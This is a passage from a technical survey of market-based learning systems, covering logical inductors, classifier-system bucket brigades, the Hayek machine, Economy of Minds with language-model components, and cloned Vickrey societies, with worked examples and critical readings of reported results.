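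If it failed, the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* would fall below, say, 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, gain at least 0.1 and start again, never risking more than 1. Prices can also reflect relationships between claims that are still undecided. For the same program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input *n* add up to a total that approaches 1, even if nothing indicates which is true.

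When there is no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the price approaches the observed frequency. For example, the claim that a very late digit of π is a 7 should be priced at about 0.1 until the digit is computed. This assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten.

### Waiting for a proof

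A trader that buys φ and "not φ" together for less than 1 gains immediately, since the pair is worth 1 in every plausible world. A trader that buys only φ has to wait, because until φ is proved, the shares are still worth 0 in some plausible world and use up part of the trader's budget. A trader can therefore profit from inconsistent prices much sooner than from prices that are consistent but wrong.

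The delay can be very long. Suppose the *n*th theorem in a sequence takes until day 2ⁿ to prove, and a trader keeps only one unsettled share at a time. It buys on day 1 and collects on day 2, buys again and collects on day 4, then on day 16, then on day 65,536. At a profit of 0.1 per share, it has earned 0.4 by then, and its next share will pay on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. Their theorem holds despite the delay because it sets no deadline.

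Late results also make it difficult to judge the market's record. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true or all are false and nobody can predict which. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but after a large block of true ones the record looks bad. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. The average error stays close to zero if an efficient program can determine each result before the next forecast is due.

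The axioms neither prove nor refute some claims. Shares in such a claim never pay out, but the criterion still constrains their price. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares while spending no more than 1 in total. The prover never rules out the worlds in which the claim is true, and in those worlds the trader's worth grows without bound. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which the criterion forbids, so the limiting price must be above 0. A similar argument shows that it must be below 1.

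This is the most debatable use of the definition, because the trader never collects anything and loses its money in the worlds where the claim is false. By contrast, the trader that bought φ and ψ at 0.2 and 0.3 had a gain in every plausible world. For a single unsettled claim, the argument rules out a limiting price of 0 or 1 but does not identify a correct price in between.

### How much the guarantees are worth

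The theorems describe only the long run. If someone sets every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, as it would be even with bad prices on a billion days. So satisfying the criterion is no evidence that the prices on any particular day are good.

For the algorithm itself, the proof does give a numerical limit of 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) on the total gain of version *b* of trader *k*. Even if the trader comparing φ with its negation is number 20 on the list, its version with a budget of 1 can gain up to about 6.3 million. On a day when the two prices add up to 0.9 or 1.1, it may gain only 0.01, so the limit allows errors of that size on about 630 million days. The algorithm may perform much better, but the proof does not guarantee it.

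No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was still outside some margin after the calculated day. A sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below 1, so the check would eventually find such a margin. But no program can decide in general what the axioms of arithmetic prove.

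The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. To cap the traders' budgets, it examines every relevant way of labelling sentences true or false, and 30 logically independent sentences allow more than a billion labellings. To find the prices, it tries one list of fractions after another until one works. A user who cares about a single conjecture cannot direct the computation towards it. The algorithm also does not make decisions, but a later section describes a related criterion for making them.

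Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run but whose basic idea is common in practical machine learning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the criterion, presents it as a partial solution to the problem named in the title.

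No increase in computing speed would remove one limitation. A logical inductor may come to price each instance of a general law near 1, as with the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the price of the law itself stays below 1 if the axioms cannot prove it. Some philosophers and logicians have wanted a reasoner to become certain of a law as it sees more and more instances, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

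### Later versions

The definition of an efficient trader is adjustable. With only linear-time traders, for example, the market would need less computation but would miss some patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing a market on a narrow subject, with a small collection of fast traders and gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They left open whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns in practice. A Python program, written to explain the theory to software engineers, implements the full algorithm.

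*Bounded Oracle Induction* replaces the weighted sum of traders with a random draw. Its algorithm picks a program, with shorter programs more likely, and then a budget *b* with probability 2^(−*b*), much like the weights in the original. A trade conditions the forecast on some statement being true.

*Market Logic I* changes the rules on debt and settlement. It keeps prices within fixed bounds, so that a fixed point still exists, and limits the total money in the economy. A trader that sells shares it does not own must hold enough cash to cover a price rise to 1, so a trader short by 3 shares needs at least 3 in cash. The market maker can check this from the trader's balance, without examining plausible worlds. The market may sometimes reveal a claim's value and fix its price from then on, as a proof would, but *Market Logic I* does not treat this as essential. If this never happens, a trader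 can profit only by trading again at a better price, so its earnings depend on what other traders will pay later rather than on what anyone can prove.

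## First-price auctions for the right to act

A market can combine many forecasts into one price, but a system that acts must give each turn to a single component. In the earliest market designs for choosing that component, the highest bidder pays its bid for the turn, and the money goes to whichever component set up the opportunity.

### Holland's bucket brigade

In Holland's classifier systems, each rule's condition is a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards, where a wildcard matches either digit. If a message on a shared list matches the condition, the rule can bid to post a message of its own, which may trigger other rules or cause an action. Holland (1985) compared the rules to middlemen in an economy. A rule with strength *S* bids

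*b* = *c* × *r* × *S*,

where *r* is the rule's specificity (the fraction of its condition that is not wildcards) and *c* is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. A winning rule's strength falls by the amount of its bid, and the rules whose messages triggered it split that amount equally. When the environment pays a reward, the rules active at that moment collect it. Holland called this scheme the bucket brigade.

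Suppose three rules with no wildcards always act in the same order, and the third earns a reward of 100. Each rule's first payment is 10. The simplest case is *c* = 1, where a rule bids everything it has.

| Episode | First rule pays | Second rule pays | Third rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The reward raises the third rule's strength in episode 1, so the third rule pays the second one more in episode 2, and the increase moves back one rule per episode. From episode 4 on, each rule pays and receives 100. With a smaller *c*, the payments gradually approach the same values. At *c* = 1/4, the third rule's payment passes 90 in episode 9, the second rule's in episode 15 and the first rule's in episode 21.

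The payments follow a familiar learning rule. A rule's strength changes by its income minus its bid, and its bid is *c* times its strength, so after each win

*b* ← *b* + *c* (income − *b*).

Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate *V* of a state's value and updates it by

*V* ← *V* + α (*r* + γ*V*′ − *V*),

where *r* is now the immediate reward, *V*′ is the estimate for the next state and α is the learning rate. The two updates are the same if the bid plays the part of *V*, the next rule's payment that of *V*′, *c* that of α, and there is no discount.

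They are slow to learn long chains, because a reward affects only one more step of the chain per episode. In a chain of 100 rules, the first rule's payment would not change until episode 101. *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, by Drugowitsch and Barry, lists several attempts to speed this up. One system recorded every rule that was active during an episode and updated them all at the end. Another added "bridging classifiers", which span the whole chain and carry the reward to all its rules at once.

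### Why Wilson changed the payments

Holland wanted his systems to form default hierarchies, in which a general rule covers most cases and more specific rules override it in the exceptions. The specificity term in the bid was meant to let the specific rules outbid the general one. But a rule's strength adjusts until its payment equals its income, whatever its specificity. With *c* = 1/8 and an income of 100, a fully specific rule ends up with a strength of 800, and one whose condition is half wildcards with 1,600. Both bid 100, so the specific rule has no advantage. If specificity raised the bid but not the amount deducted, both strengths would settle at 800, and the specific rule would bid 100 and the general rule 50.

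Wilson's experiments in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* also suggested that the amount a rule pays should not depend on its specificity, and that having rules bid against one another did not improve their performance. He used a simplified classifier system and cautioned that the standard one might behave differently.

In 1994 Stewart Wilson published ZCS, the zeroth-level classifier system, a simplified design with no message list. The system picks an action at random, with stronger rules having better odds, and all the matching rules that recommend that action then pay a fifth of their strength into a common pool. The rules behind the previous action share the pool after it is multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually 0.71. This makes the payments close to Q-learning, the standard algorithm for estimating action values.

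The discount fixes a defect in the three-rule example. Without it, every rule ends up paying 100, as would every rule in a chain of ten, so a rule's strength does not depend on whether its route is short or long. With γ = 0.71, the first rule ends up paying about 50 in the chain of three and about 5 in the chain of ten. But money disappears at every step, so ZCS does not conserve it.

Wilson's XCS, from 1995, went further and stopped using earnings to decide which rules survive. When strength is based on earnings, a rule that earns 100 in one situation and nothing in another has a strength that reflects its average of 50, so in the second situation it beats a rule that would reliably earn 30 there. XCS instead gives each rule a prediction of its payoff and breeds the rules whose predictions are accurate, even if the predicted payoff is small. This makes the system closer to Q-learning with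 a compact memory than to an economy.

### The Hayek machine

Baum kept the economy and blamed its failures on poorly defined property rights. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already partly taken this approach in 1987 with a design called PSALMs, in which the total amount of money changed only through rewards and consumption. PSALMs also inspired a version for neural networks, the neural bucket brigade. But Kwee and colleagues point out that the components of PSALMs could still take one another's money and spend it on things that did not help the system.

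*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes Hayek3, the third version of the Hayek machine. Its components are small programs. At any moment one of them owns the world, meaning the whole state of the problem, and ownership passes from one program to another.

1. Each component simulates its program on the current state and returns a number, which serves as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is less.
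2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner, carries out its actions and collects any reward they bring.
3. The new owner receives the winning bid in the next auction.

A component with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself and provides the copy's starting capital. In return, it takes about a tenth of the copy's later profits. Every component pays a tax of one millionth of a unit per instruction it executes. If a component's wealth drops below its starting capital, the system deletes it and returns the remaining wealth to its creator.

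One recorded run solved a sliding-car puzzle that paid a reward of 13. Four components, here called A to D, won the auctions.

| Winner | Pays | Then receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.75 | 7.37 from B |
| B | 7.37 | 9.21 from C |
| C | 9.21 | 13.74 from D |
| D | 13.74 | 13.85 from itself |
| D | 13.85 | 13.00 in reward |

A, B and C gained 0.62, 1.84 and 4.53. D won two auctions in a row and paid itself in the second, so keeping the world cost it nothing. It lost 0.74 on this puzzle because it slightly overestimated the reward, but it was making a profit on others. The rising bids show that the components could detect when a solution was getting closer.

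### The failure each rule prevents

Giving the world a single owner prevents free riding. In Holland's system, many rules are active at once and share the reward. If four rules share 100, each gets 25. If a fifth rule joins and reduces the reward to 80, it still earns 16, while the other four lose 9 each. In the Hayek machine, the fifth rule could act only by buying the world at the going price, so it would bear the loss itself.

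Ownership also has to include the right to refuse a sale. In an auction, an owner can refuse by outbidding everyone else, as D did, but a lottery among the bidders takes this right away. If the bids are 90 and 10 and the odds are proportional to them, the low bidder gets the world a tenth of the time, and the high bidder wins 20 lotteries in a row only 12% of the time. When Baum and Durdanovic replaced the auction with a lottery like Wilson's and changed nothing else, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks.

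Baum and Durdanovic also tried runs without conserving money. Whenever the rules, or a bug in the code, allowed components to create money, the population learned to exploit that and stopped solving problems. Baum had seen the same thing when newcomers arrived with money from outside the system. Taxing computation removed money from the system, and if the tax exceeded roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs.

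Bankruptcy is needed because a component that overestimates what it can achieve will outbid better-informed rivals, and it would keep control forever if it could not run out of money. The creator's stake extends this penalty to reproduction, since a component that produces useless copies loses the capital it gave them.

A newcomer that enters by outbidding gets a trial but stays only if it is an improvement. Suppose an incumbent pays 60 for the world and sells it for 60. A newcomer that bids 61 takes its place and survives only if it can sell for at least 61. The previous owner gains 1, and the incumbent loses a turn on which it was only breaking even. Whoever buys from the newcomer must recover the higher price in the same way, so the extra money must ultimately come from the world. Baum had claimed this property for the first version of the machine, stating that a component can enter if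 and only if it has a higher expected payoff than its direct competitors.

The argument requires components that accept only profitable trades. Hayek3's components start as random code, so at best the irrational ones go broke and leave a population for which the argument holds.

These rules also exclude some programs that a person would naturally write. A programmer might give an exception a bid of 80 so that it overrides a default rule that bids 60. If the default rule then takes over again, the exception pays 80 and receives 60 each time, and soon goes bankrupt. A chain is stable only if the component that follows each one bids more, on average, than the one before it. Baum and Durdanovic say this is why the first Hayek machine could solve large problems only with extra rewards for partial progress.

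### Blocks, cubes and cars

Their main test was a version of blocks world, an old planning problem, with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template of *n* blocks that the program cannot touch. The other three hold the same colours in a random arrangement. The program must move one block at a time until the second stack matches the template, then declare that it has finished. It receives a reward of *n* for a correct copy and nothing for partial progress. With three colours and a height of 200, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible templates, so no method can learn them one by one.

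In most runs the components could call a function that counts how many blocks, starting from the bottom of the second stack, are already correct. This is a strong hint. The population evolved bids that rose in proportion to the count, and its members fell into three types:

- a few "cleaners", which remove incorrect blocks from the second stack;
- about a thousand "stackers", which each try a different way of adding correct ones;
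- "closers", which declare the problem finished.

When a wrong block lies near the bottom, the count is low, so all the stackers bid little and a cleaner wins. After that, the stacker that would add the most correct blocks bids the most. On a large problem, hundreds of components may act in sequence before any reward arrives.

| Method | Without the counting function | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek3 | about 50 blocks | 100 blocks almost every time; almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run |
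| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | 4 blocks | 8 blocks |

The neural network was tested on an easier version of the task, in which the program did not have to recognise when it had finished. On that version, genetic programming, which breeds whole programs instead of components, solved at most 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block ones. The abstract's claim that Hayek3 solved "almost all" 200-block problems is generous, since its best run solved almost 90%. The scores also exclude any attempt during which a new component entered, because new components often caused failures. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz processor.

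Hayek3 had to build its own count in the runs without the function. It usually found an approximation that counted matching blocks but mishandled empty positions. Baum and Durdanovic then added an instruction that picks one of two branches at random, and mutations that make the choice permanent. This gave evolution an intermediate step between two programs, and the population reliably discovered the exact count. But computing it made each run perhaps 100 times slower, so after a week these populations had reached only 20 blocks.

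The machine made less progress on harder puzzles. It learned to solve 80% of Rubik's cubes scrambled by 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled by 30, then stopped improving. As a cube nears completion, it takes a longer sequence of moves to make progress without undoing earlier work, and random mutation becomes very unlikely to find one. On the 40 puzzles sold with the sliding-car game Rush Hour, the best run could solve nine at once, and all the runs together solved 15. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles.

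The components' language also mattered. Hayek2 used a machine-like code, and *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* (1998) reports that it solved blocks-world problems more effectively than a hill-climbing program. Baum and Durdanovic later called the language ineffective and incomprehensible to humans. They reported that Hayek4, which used rules that rewrite strings of text, evolved a set of five rules that solves blocks-world problems of any size.

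### Replication and memory

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 in 2001 and could not reproduce that result. Their system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems when they installed the five rules by hand, but it typically got stuck at five blocks when it had to search for rules itself. Unlike the original, their version gave each component one rule instead of several, fixed the reward at 100 whatever the size of the problem, and used temporal-difference learning to adjust the bids. Because of these differences, the failure does not clearly refute the original result, but they concluded that keeping a Hayek machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

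In one test, they started with the five correct rules and allowed components to have children, but switched off mutation. Progress slowed sharply. They suspected the cause was the newcomers, which always outbid the incumbents and so kept interrupting a solution that already worked.

Kwee and colleagues also gave the machine a memory. All the earlier problems had been fully observable, meaning that the current input contains everything needed to choose well, but now they used a small maze that is not. Food lies below the middle of a corridor, and a component sees only whether each of the four neighbouring squares is free. A square to the left of the food looks the same as one to the right, yet the correct move is east from the first and west from the second. Cliff and Ross (1995) had earlier added memory registers to Wilson's system in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*.

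The machine's memory is a single bit that any component can read as part of the state or change as its action. After about 1,000 attempts, the population had found a solution. On routes from the left, the bit is 0 by the time the machine reaches the ambiguous square, and on routes from the right it is 1. One component moves east if the bit is 0, and another moves west if it is 1.

Writing the bit brings no reward by itself. The component that writes it earns money because a later component will pay for a world in which the bit is set correctly, just as the planner in Economy of Minds profits from a good plan. The population rose above 1,000 during the search and ended with eight members. Their solution wasted one step on some routes because the component that starts the journey required the bit to be 1 when it could have ignored the memory.

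This is a very small success, since the maze requires one bit of memory and its longest solution takes six actions. But it shows that the payments can reward storing information as well as making physical moves.

### Language models as components

Economy of Minds, from June 2026, adapts the Hayek machine, replacing its small programs with prompted language models. The winner of each auction still pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any immediate reward. A newcomer bids the highest competing bid plus a small random premium, and keeps that bid from then on. Qi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this rule worked better than bids written by the language model, the same constant bid for every agent, or bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system. They note that Baum had found speculative bubbles when bids could adapt.

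Bids in the population can still rise through turnover. Suppose a turn is worth 10, the incumbent bids 7 and the premium is 0.5. The incumbent makes a profit of 3 on each win, accumulates wealth and is copied. The copy enters at 7.5 and wins the turns, then a copy of that one enters at 8, and so on. A newcomer that bids 10.5 loses 0.5 per win until it goes bankrupt, and then the highest surviving bid wins the turn.

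Hayek3's components simulate their actions before bidding, so their bids depend on the state they would reach. In Qi and colleagues' system, a language-model component doesn't do this and makes the same bid in every situation where it is eligible. A component with a good average can therefore win in situations it handles badly, which is the problem that led Wilson to XCS. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each bid averages over the cases in which the component wins, and call the approximation coarse.

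The other difference is where newcomers get their starting money. In a Hayek machine it comes from their creators, whereas the published algorithm for Economy of Minds shows no deduction from the parent. Baum and Durdanovic found that money from outside destroyed cooperation. Regular rent and a cap on the population may prevent this in Economy of Minds, but none of the reported experiments tests whether they do.

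The new system has a much better source of new components. Random mutation could not find the next useful piece of code for Rubik's cube, but a language model can read a failed component's prompt and propose a sensible correction. In the run on scientific questions, the prompt of one "executer" grew over five generations from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns, or substituting the answer back into the original equations. The system succeeded on 11 of the 40 training questions, and descendants of this executer were responsible for nine of those successes.

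### Results on five tasks

The systems in the comparison column use the same language model as Economy of Minds, except DOSA, which is a conventional optimiser for chip design. Lower is better in the last two rows.

| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, single agent |
| Financial research (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, single agent; 50.0, evolving agents |
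| Scientific research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, evolving agents |
| Accelerator design (energy × delay) | 39.3 | – | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, DOSA |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolved by a single coding agent |

The "evolving agents" have access to every tool and improve by sharing experience, without a market. Qi and colleagues took the single agent's 51.9% on MATH from the model's officially published results rather than running the test themselves. A second model, Gemma-2-9B, rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against a published 44.3% for the model alone. The 57.0% run also stands out from the others. When Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by 10, cut rewards to a fifth or raised them fourfold, the best run reached 47.0%. The means were closer together, at 41.8%, 39.0% and 40.9%, so the average result does not depend on precise tuning.

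The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so each question counts for 5 percentage points. On financial research, the population's mean was half a question above the evolving agents' mean. The paper's headline figure of 60.0% comes from a single training curve. On scientific research, 20.0% means four correct answers, and Qi and colleagues calculated the mean and best scores from checkpoints saved during training. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions inflates the result.

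In accelerator design, the population searched for ways to map 24 neural-network operations onto a chip. Its average score was 39.3, about half of DOSA's (lower is better). A single agent with the same language model scored 43.1, achieving about nine tenths of the improvement over DOSA, so the market itself lowered the score by 9%.

The cloud task gives the strongest result. The components edited a program that routes data between cloud providers, starting from a version with a cost of about 1,035, according to Qi and colleagues on the project's website. After 30 episodes, their average cost was 28% below that of OpenEvolve, the single coding agent, which ran for 300 iterations. The best of 30 attempts by a group of agents that did not evolve only lowered the cost to 999. Repeated attempts alone are not enough to produce the improvement, but this comparison does not separate the effect of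 payments from that of rewriting prompts.

The ablations on financial research come closer to separating the effects of bidding and turnover. Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Without copies of the richest components, the mean fell to 33.5%, below the 45.0% that the population scored before any training, although one run still reached 60.0%. This fits the earlier sign that turnover mattered more than bidding. But none of the ablations keeps the rewriting and selects components by task score alone, which would show whether wealth is a better guide than the score.

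Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist component with all four financial research tools would replace specialists with one tool each. The generalist's descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh training task, then fell to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight members. The researchers attribute this to the generalist's prompt, which accumulated broad instructions while the specialists' prompts became more precise.

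### What the theorems assume

The first of four theorems in the appendix to Economy of Minds establishes the limit on surviving bids mentioned earlier. In a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid lies between *V* − ε and *V*, where *V* is what the turn is worth to the best possible component and ε is the largest premium. The upper limit follows from the law of large numbers, because a component that pays more than it earns on average must eventually go bankrupt. The lower limit holds because a component with a positive average profit has some chance of never going bankrupt, although early bad luck may ruin it. If good newcomers keep arriving, one of them will survive.

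The theorem assumes that near-optimal newcomers keep appearing whenever bids are too low. Finding them is the hard part of the search, and the Hayek machine failed to do so on Rubik's cube. The theorem also assumes that a component's earnings have a fixed distribution, but most components earn the next winner's bid, which changes as the population evolves. A component that bids 9.5 because its successor pays 10 will start to lose money if the successor goes bankrupt and its replacement pays 6. The proof also treats successive earnings as independent, which does not follow from a fixed distribution, and ignores rent when calculating a component's chance of survival.

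The second theorem shows that a reward for the final outcome is enough if the auction already picks a nearly optimal component at every step. If each choice falls short by at most 0.1 over an undiscounted task of ten steps, the total shortfall is at most 1. The third theorem, the regret bound, assumes that bids are close to the true action values. Neither theorem shows how the population comes to meet these conditions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point to work by Chang and colleagues, who replaced the first-price rule with a second-price one and proved that an optimal equilibrium exists.

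The fourth theorem, which has only a sketch of a proof, compares the payments to Shapley values. It assumes that each bid equals the value of finishing the remaining work, and concludes that a component's income reflects what its step added. This is the component's contribution in the order in which the steps occurred, whereas a Shapley value averages its contribution over all possible orders.

Two further results concern components that try to cheat. A component that always bids more than it earns, by at least a fixed margin, goes bankrupt in finite time. A coalition is harder to eliminate because payments between its members cancel out, so they can bid as high as they like to one another. Qi and colleagues prove that a coalition disappears if it and every smaller group that could remain from it lose money in dealings with outsiders. A coalition that breaks even can survive indefinitely,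 and they acknowledge that it may become a monopoly.

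## Second-price auctions and duplicate components

In the Hayek machine and Economy of Minds, bankruptcy removes the components that bid too much. Chang and colleagues looked for a payment rule that would give components an incentive to bid their action values, so that each could learn its own bids. In their design, the cloned Vickrey society, the winner pays the second-highest bid and every component has a duplicate.

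### Buying a state and selling the next one

Each component has a fixed transformation, such as a step to the left, and a bidding policy that it learns. All the components bid for the current state. The highest bidder applies its transformation, collects any reward, and sells the resulting state in the next auction. Its payoff is

*r* + γ · (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now),

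where *r* is the reward and γ the discount factor. Losers get nothing.

In the two-step task from the first section, with γ = 0.9, "prepare" (worth 9) competes with "grab" (3), and then "finish" (10) competes with "quit" (1). If each component bids its action value, prepare and finish win, so the system acts optimally. Prepare pays 3 and receives 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 6. Finish pays 1 and receives 10, a gain of 9.

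If an outsider who knew the action values paid each winner the value of its action, each auction would be independent of the others, and truthful bidding would be a dominant strategy. But a system with access to such an outsider would not need the auction.

When the revenue comes from the next auction instead, truthful bidding is no longer dominant. If finish bid only 2, prepare would receive 1.8 for the second state. If prepare still bid its action value of 9, it would win the first turn at a price of 3 and lose 1.2. Bidding 9 is best for prepare only if the later components also bid their action values. Its revenue then equals its action value, so truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium.

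Chang and colleagues also prove that truthful bidding is the only equilibrium for tasks with a fixed number of steps. No auction follows the last step, so truthful bidding is dominant there, and we can rule out every other bid. That fixes the revenue of the components one step earlier, which makes truthful bidding dominant for them too. The same argument then applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

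### Overbids that cost nothing

In the bad equilibrium from the first section, a component that values the turn at 1 wins by bidding 100, while its rival, which values the turn at 2, bids 0. Step-by-step elimination rules this equilibrium out, because a bid of 100 never does better than a bid of 1 and does worse if the rival bids between 1 and 100. But a component that learns from experience can learn this only if the rival bids in that range, and the rival gains nothing by doing so. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't show that learning will reach it. Chang and colleagues describe the learning dynamics of such societies as an open problem.

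In a chain of auctions, an overbid also distorts the bids of components that act earlier. Suppose grab gives 20 instead of 3, so that it is the better first action. If finish bids 50 instead of 10, it still pays only quit's bid of 1, so it loses nothing by overbidding. But the overbid raises prepare's expected revenue from the second state to 0.9 × 50 = 45, so prepare outbids grab. The system gets a reward of 10 when it could have had 20. Chang and colleagues call this inflation of earlier values a market bubble. A bubble can form because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, and the auction creates the difference.

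Their remedy is to give each transformation to at least two components. If both copies of finish bid 10, the winner pays 10, and prepare's revenue is also based on a bid of 10. The auction then conserves money, apart from the discount.

This holds when both copies bid truthfully, but duplication does not remove the other equilibria. If one copy of finish bids 50 and the other bids 10, the winner pays 10 and breaks even, so it has no reason to lower its bid and the bubble remains. The example with bids of 100 and 0 is also still an equilibrium after adding two duplicates that bid 0.

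Chang and colleagues implemented the duplicates in a way that makes overbidding more costly. Both copies share one bidding network, which outputs a probability distribution, and each copy draws its own bid from that distribution. If the network favours bids around 50, the winner pays around 50 for a turn worth 10, and training pushes the bids down. Chang and colleagues also tried separate networks for the two copies and found little difference in overall performance.

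### Three ways to settle a sale

Since the copies draw their bids at random, the two highest bids usually differ, and it matters which of them the buyer pays and which the seller receives. Chang and colleagues compared three rules for this. The table shows a sale in which the two highest bids are 10 and 6, and it leaves out the discount.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Money created | Weakness |
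|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 10 | 10 | 0 | Buyers gain by bidding below their values |
| Vickrey | 6 | 10 | 4 | Overbids inflate earlier values |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 6 | 6 | 0 | Sellers get too little when competition is weak |

Under the credit-conserving rule, a component still has an incentive to bid truthfully, but it may receive less than the true value of what it sells. The three rules give the same result if the two highest bids are equal.

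### Tests on small problems

In these experiments, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained each bidding network to raise its component's immediate payoff. The components did not have to plan ahead, because the next auction's price already reflected expected future rewards.

The simplest test was a bandit, a task with a single state, in which four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The program left out a random subset of components in each round so that all of them sometimes won. Over three runs, the duplicated society bid closest to the four rewards and chose actions best, compared with a first-price auction, a second-price auction without duplicates, and a version in which winners kept the reward and paid nothing. Without duplicates, the second-price bids were more spread out because a component that outbids its nearest rival by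 a wide margin can win without learning its exact value.

Chain tested whether a reward could pass back through several sales. The system starts at the left end of a row of six states and receives a reward of 0.8 if it reaches the right end within 20 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used, moving right from the first state is worth about 0.77.

Without duplicates, no payment rule led to the optimal behaviour. Under the bucket brigade, the components bid almost nothing because each tried to buy as cheaply as possible. Under the credit-conserving rule, "right" values the last move at 0.8, but the component that sells it the state receives only the second-highest bid, made by "left". Moving left earns no reward, only the second-highest bid in the previous state, so the prices shrink towards zero.

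With duplicates, the credit-conserving rule learned fastest and produced bids closer to the action values than the bucket brigade did. Under the plain Vickrey rule, bids were near the action values even without duplicates, but "left" outbid "right" in a bubble that persisted when duplicates were added. In practice, then, the payment rule mattered as well.

Duality shows how the credit-conserving rule can fail even when every component's estimate of its earnings is exact. It has two ordinary states, A and B, and a trap with endless negative rewards. In B, the first component earns 0.5 and moves the system to A, while the second earns 0.3 and keeps it in B. In A, the second component earns 0.5 and returns the system to B, but the first would send it into the trap. The best policy alternates between A and B and earns 0.5 per step.

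Without duplicates, the first component bids 0 in A, so the second-highest bid there is 0. Moving to A therefore brings no sale revenue, and winning in B is worth only 0.5 to the first component. If the second component wins in B, it gets 0.3 and sells B again at the second-highest bid of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, winning B is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.795 to the second component, so it keeps winning and the system earns 0.3 per step forever.

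With duplicates, two copies of the second component compete for A and bid its price up to full value. Winning in B is then worth 50 to the first component and 49.8 to the second, so the first component, which is the right one, wins by a small margin. In the experiment, the society with duplicates learned a better policy than the society without them. Chang and colleagues ran Chain and Duality five times each.

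### Larger transformations

The transformations can also be whole skills. In Two Rooms, a grid world, the components were three pre-trained programs, one each for opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. The society first learned to earn a reward at the green goal, and then the reward moved to the blue one. The main baseline was a single network that chose among the same three programs. The society learned the first task with fewer samples than this baseline and adapted to the second much faster. A network that chose individual movements never learned even the first task.

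Chang and colleagues suggest that local payments let the components learn more independently. During adaptation, more of the single network's weights changed, and by larger amounts. The researchers call this analysis suggestive, and with only three runs it does not establish the cause.

In Mental Rotation, the program rotated an image of a handwritten digit by 60 degrees in one of two directions and then shifted it in one of four. Each of six components could apply one rotation or shift, and the system earned 1 if a pre-trained classifier then recognised the digit. The society reached a mean return of 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over three runs. This result shows that an auction can assemble a short sequence of image operations, but Chang and colleagues report no baseline for this task, so it is unclear whether the auction does better than another method.

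### Changing one decision without disturbing the rest

A second paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), examines the explanation they offered for Two Rooms. It gives the example of a restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas and another adds the meat. If the meat makes customers ill, only the second cook should change something. A learning algorithm has modular credit assignment if, given what happened and how the components currently behave, the correction to one decision contains no information about the correction to another.

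Formally, knowing one correction must not allow a shorter program for producing the other. No algorithm can check this in general, so the researchers instead draw a graph of how a learning algorithm computes its corrections and look for hidden quantities that affect more than one of them. A designer can do this before any training. The main classes of reinforcement-learning algorithms compare as follows:

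- Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, fail because the probabilities must sum to 1. The term that ensures this affects the correction to every action.
- Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead fail because corrections at different steps share a sum of later rewards.
- One-step temporal-difference methods pass, provided that no two states in the sequence lead to the same next state. If two did, their corrections would share that state's estimated value.

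The components must also have separate parameters, which excludes the usual deep Q-network, where one network estimates the values of all actions. The researchers knew of only one existing method with neural networks that met both conditions, the cloned Vickrey society. But they note that other one-step methods would also qualify if each action had its own network, so modularity does not require an auction.

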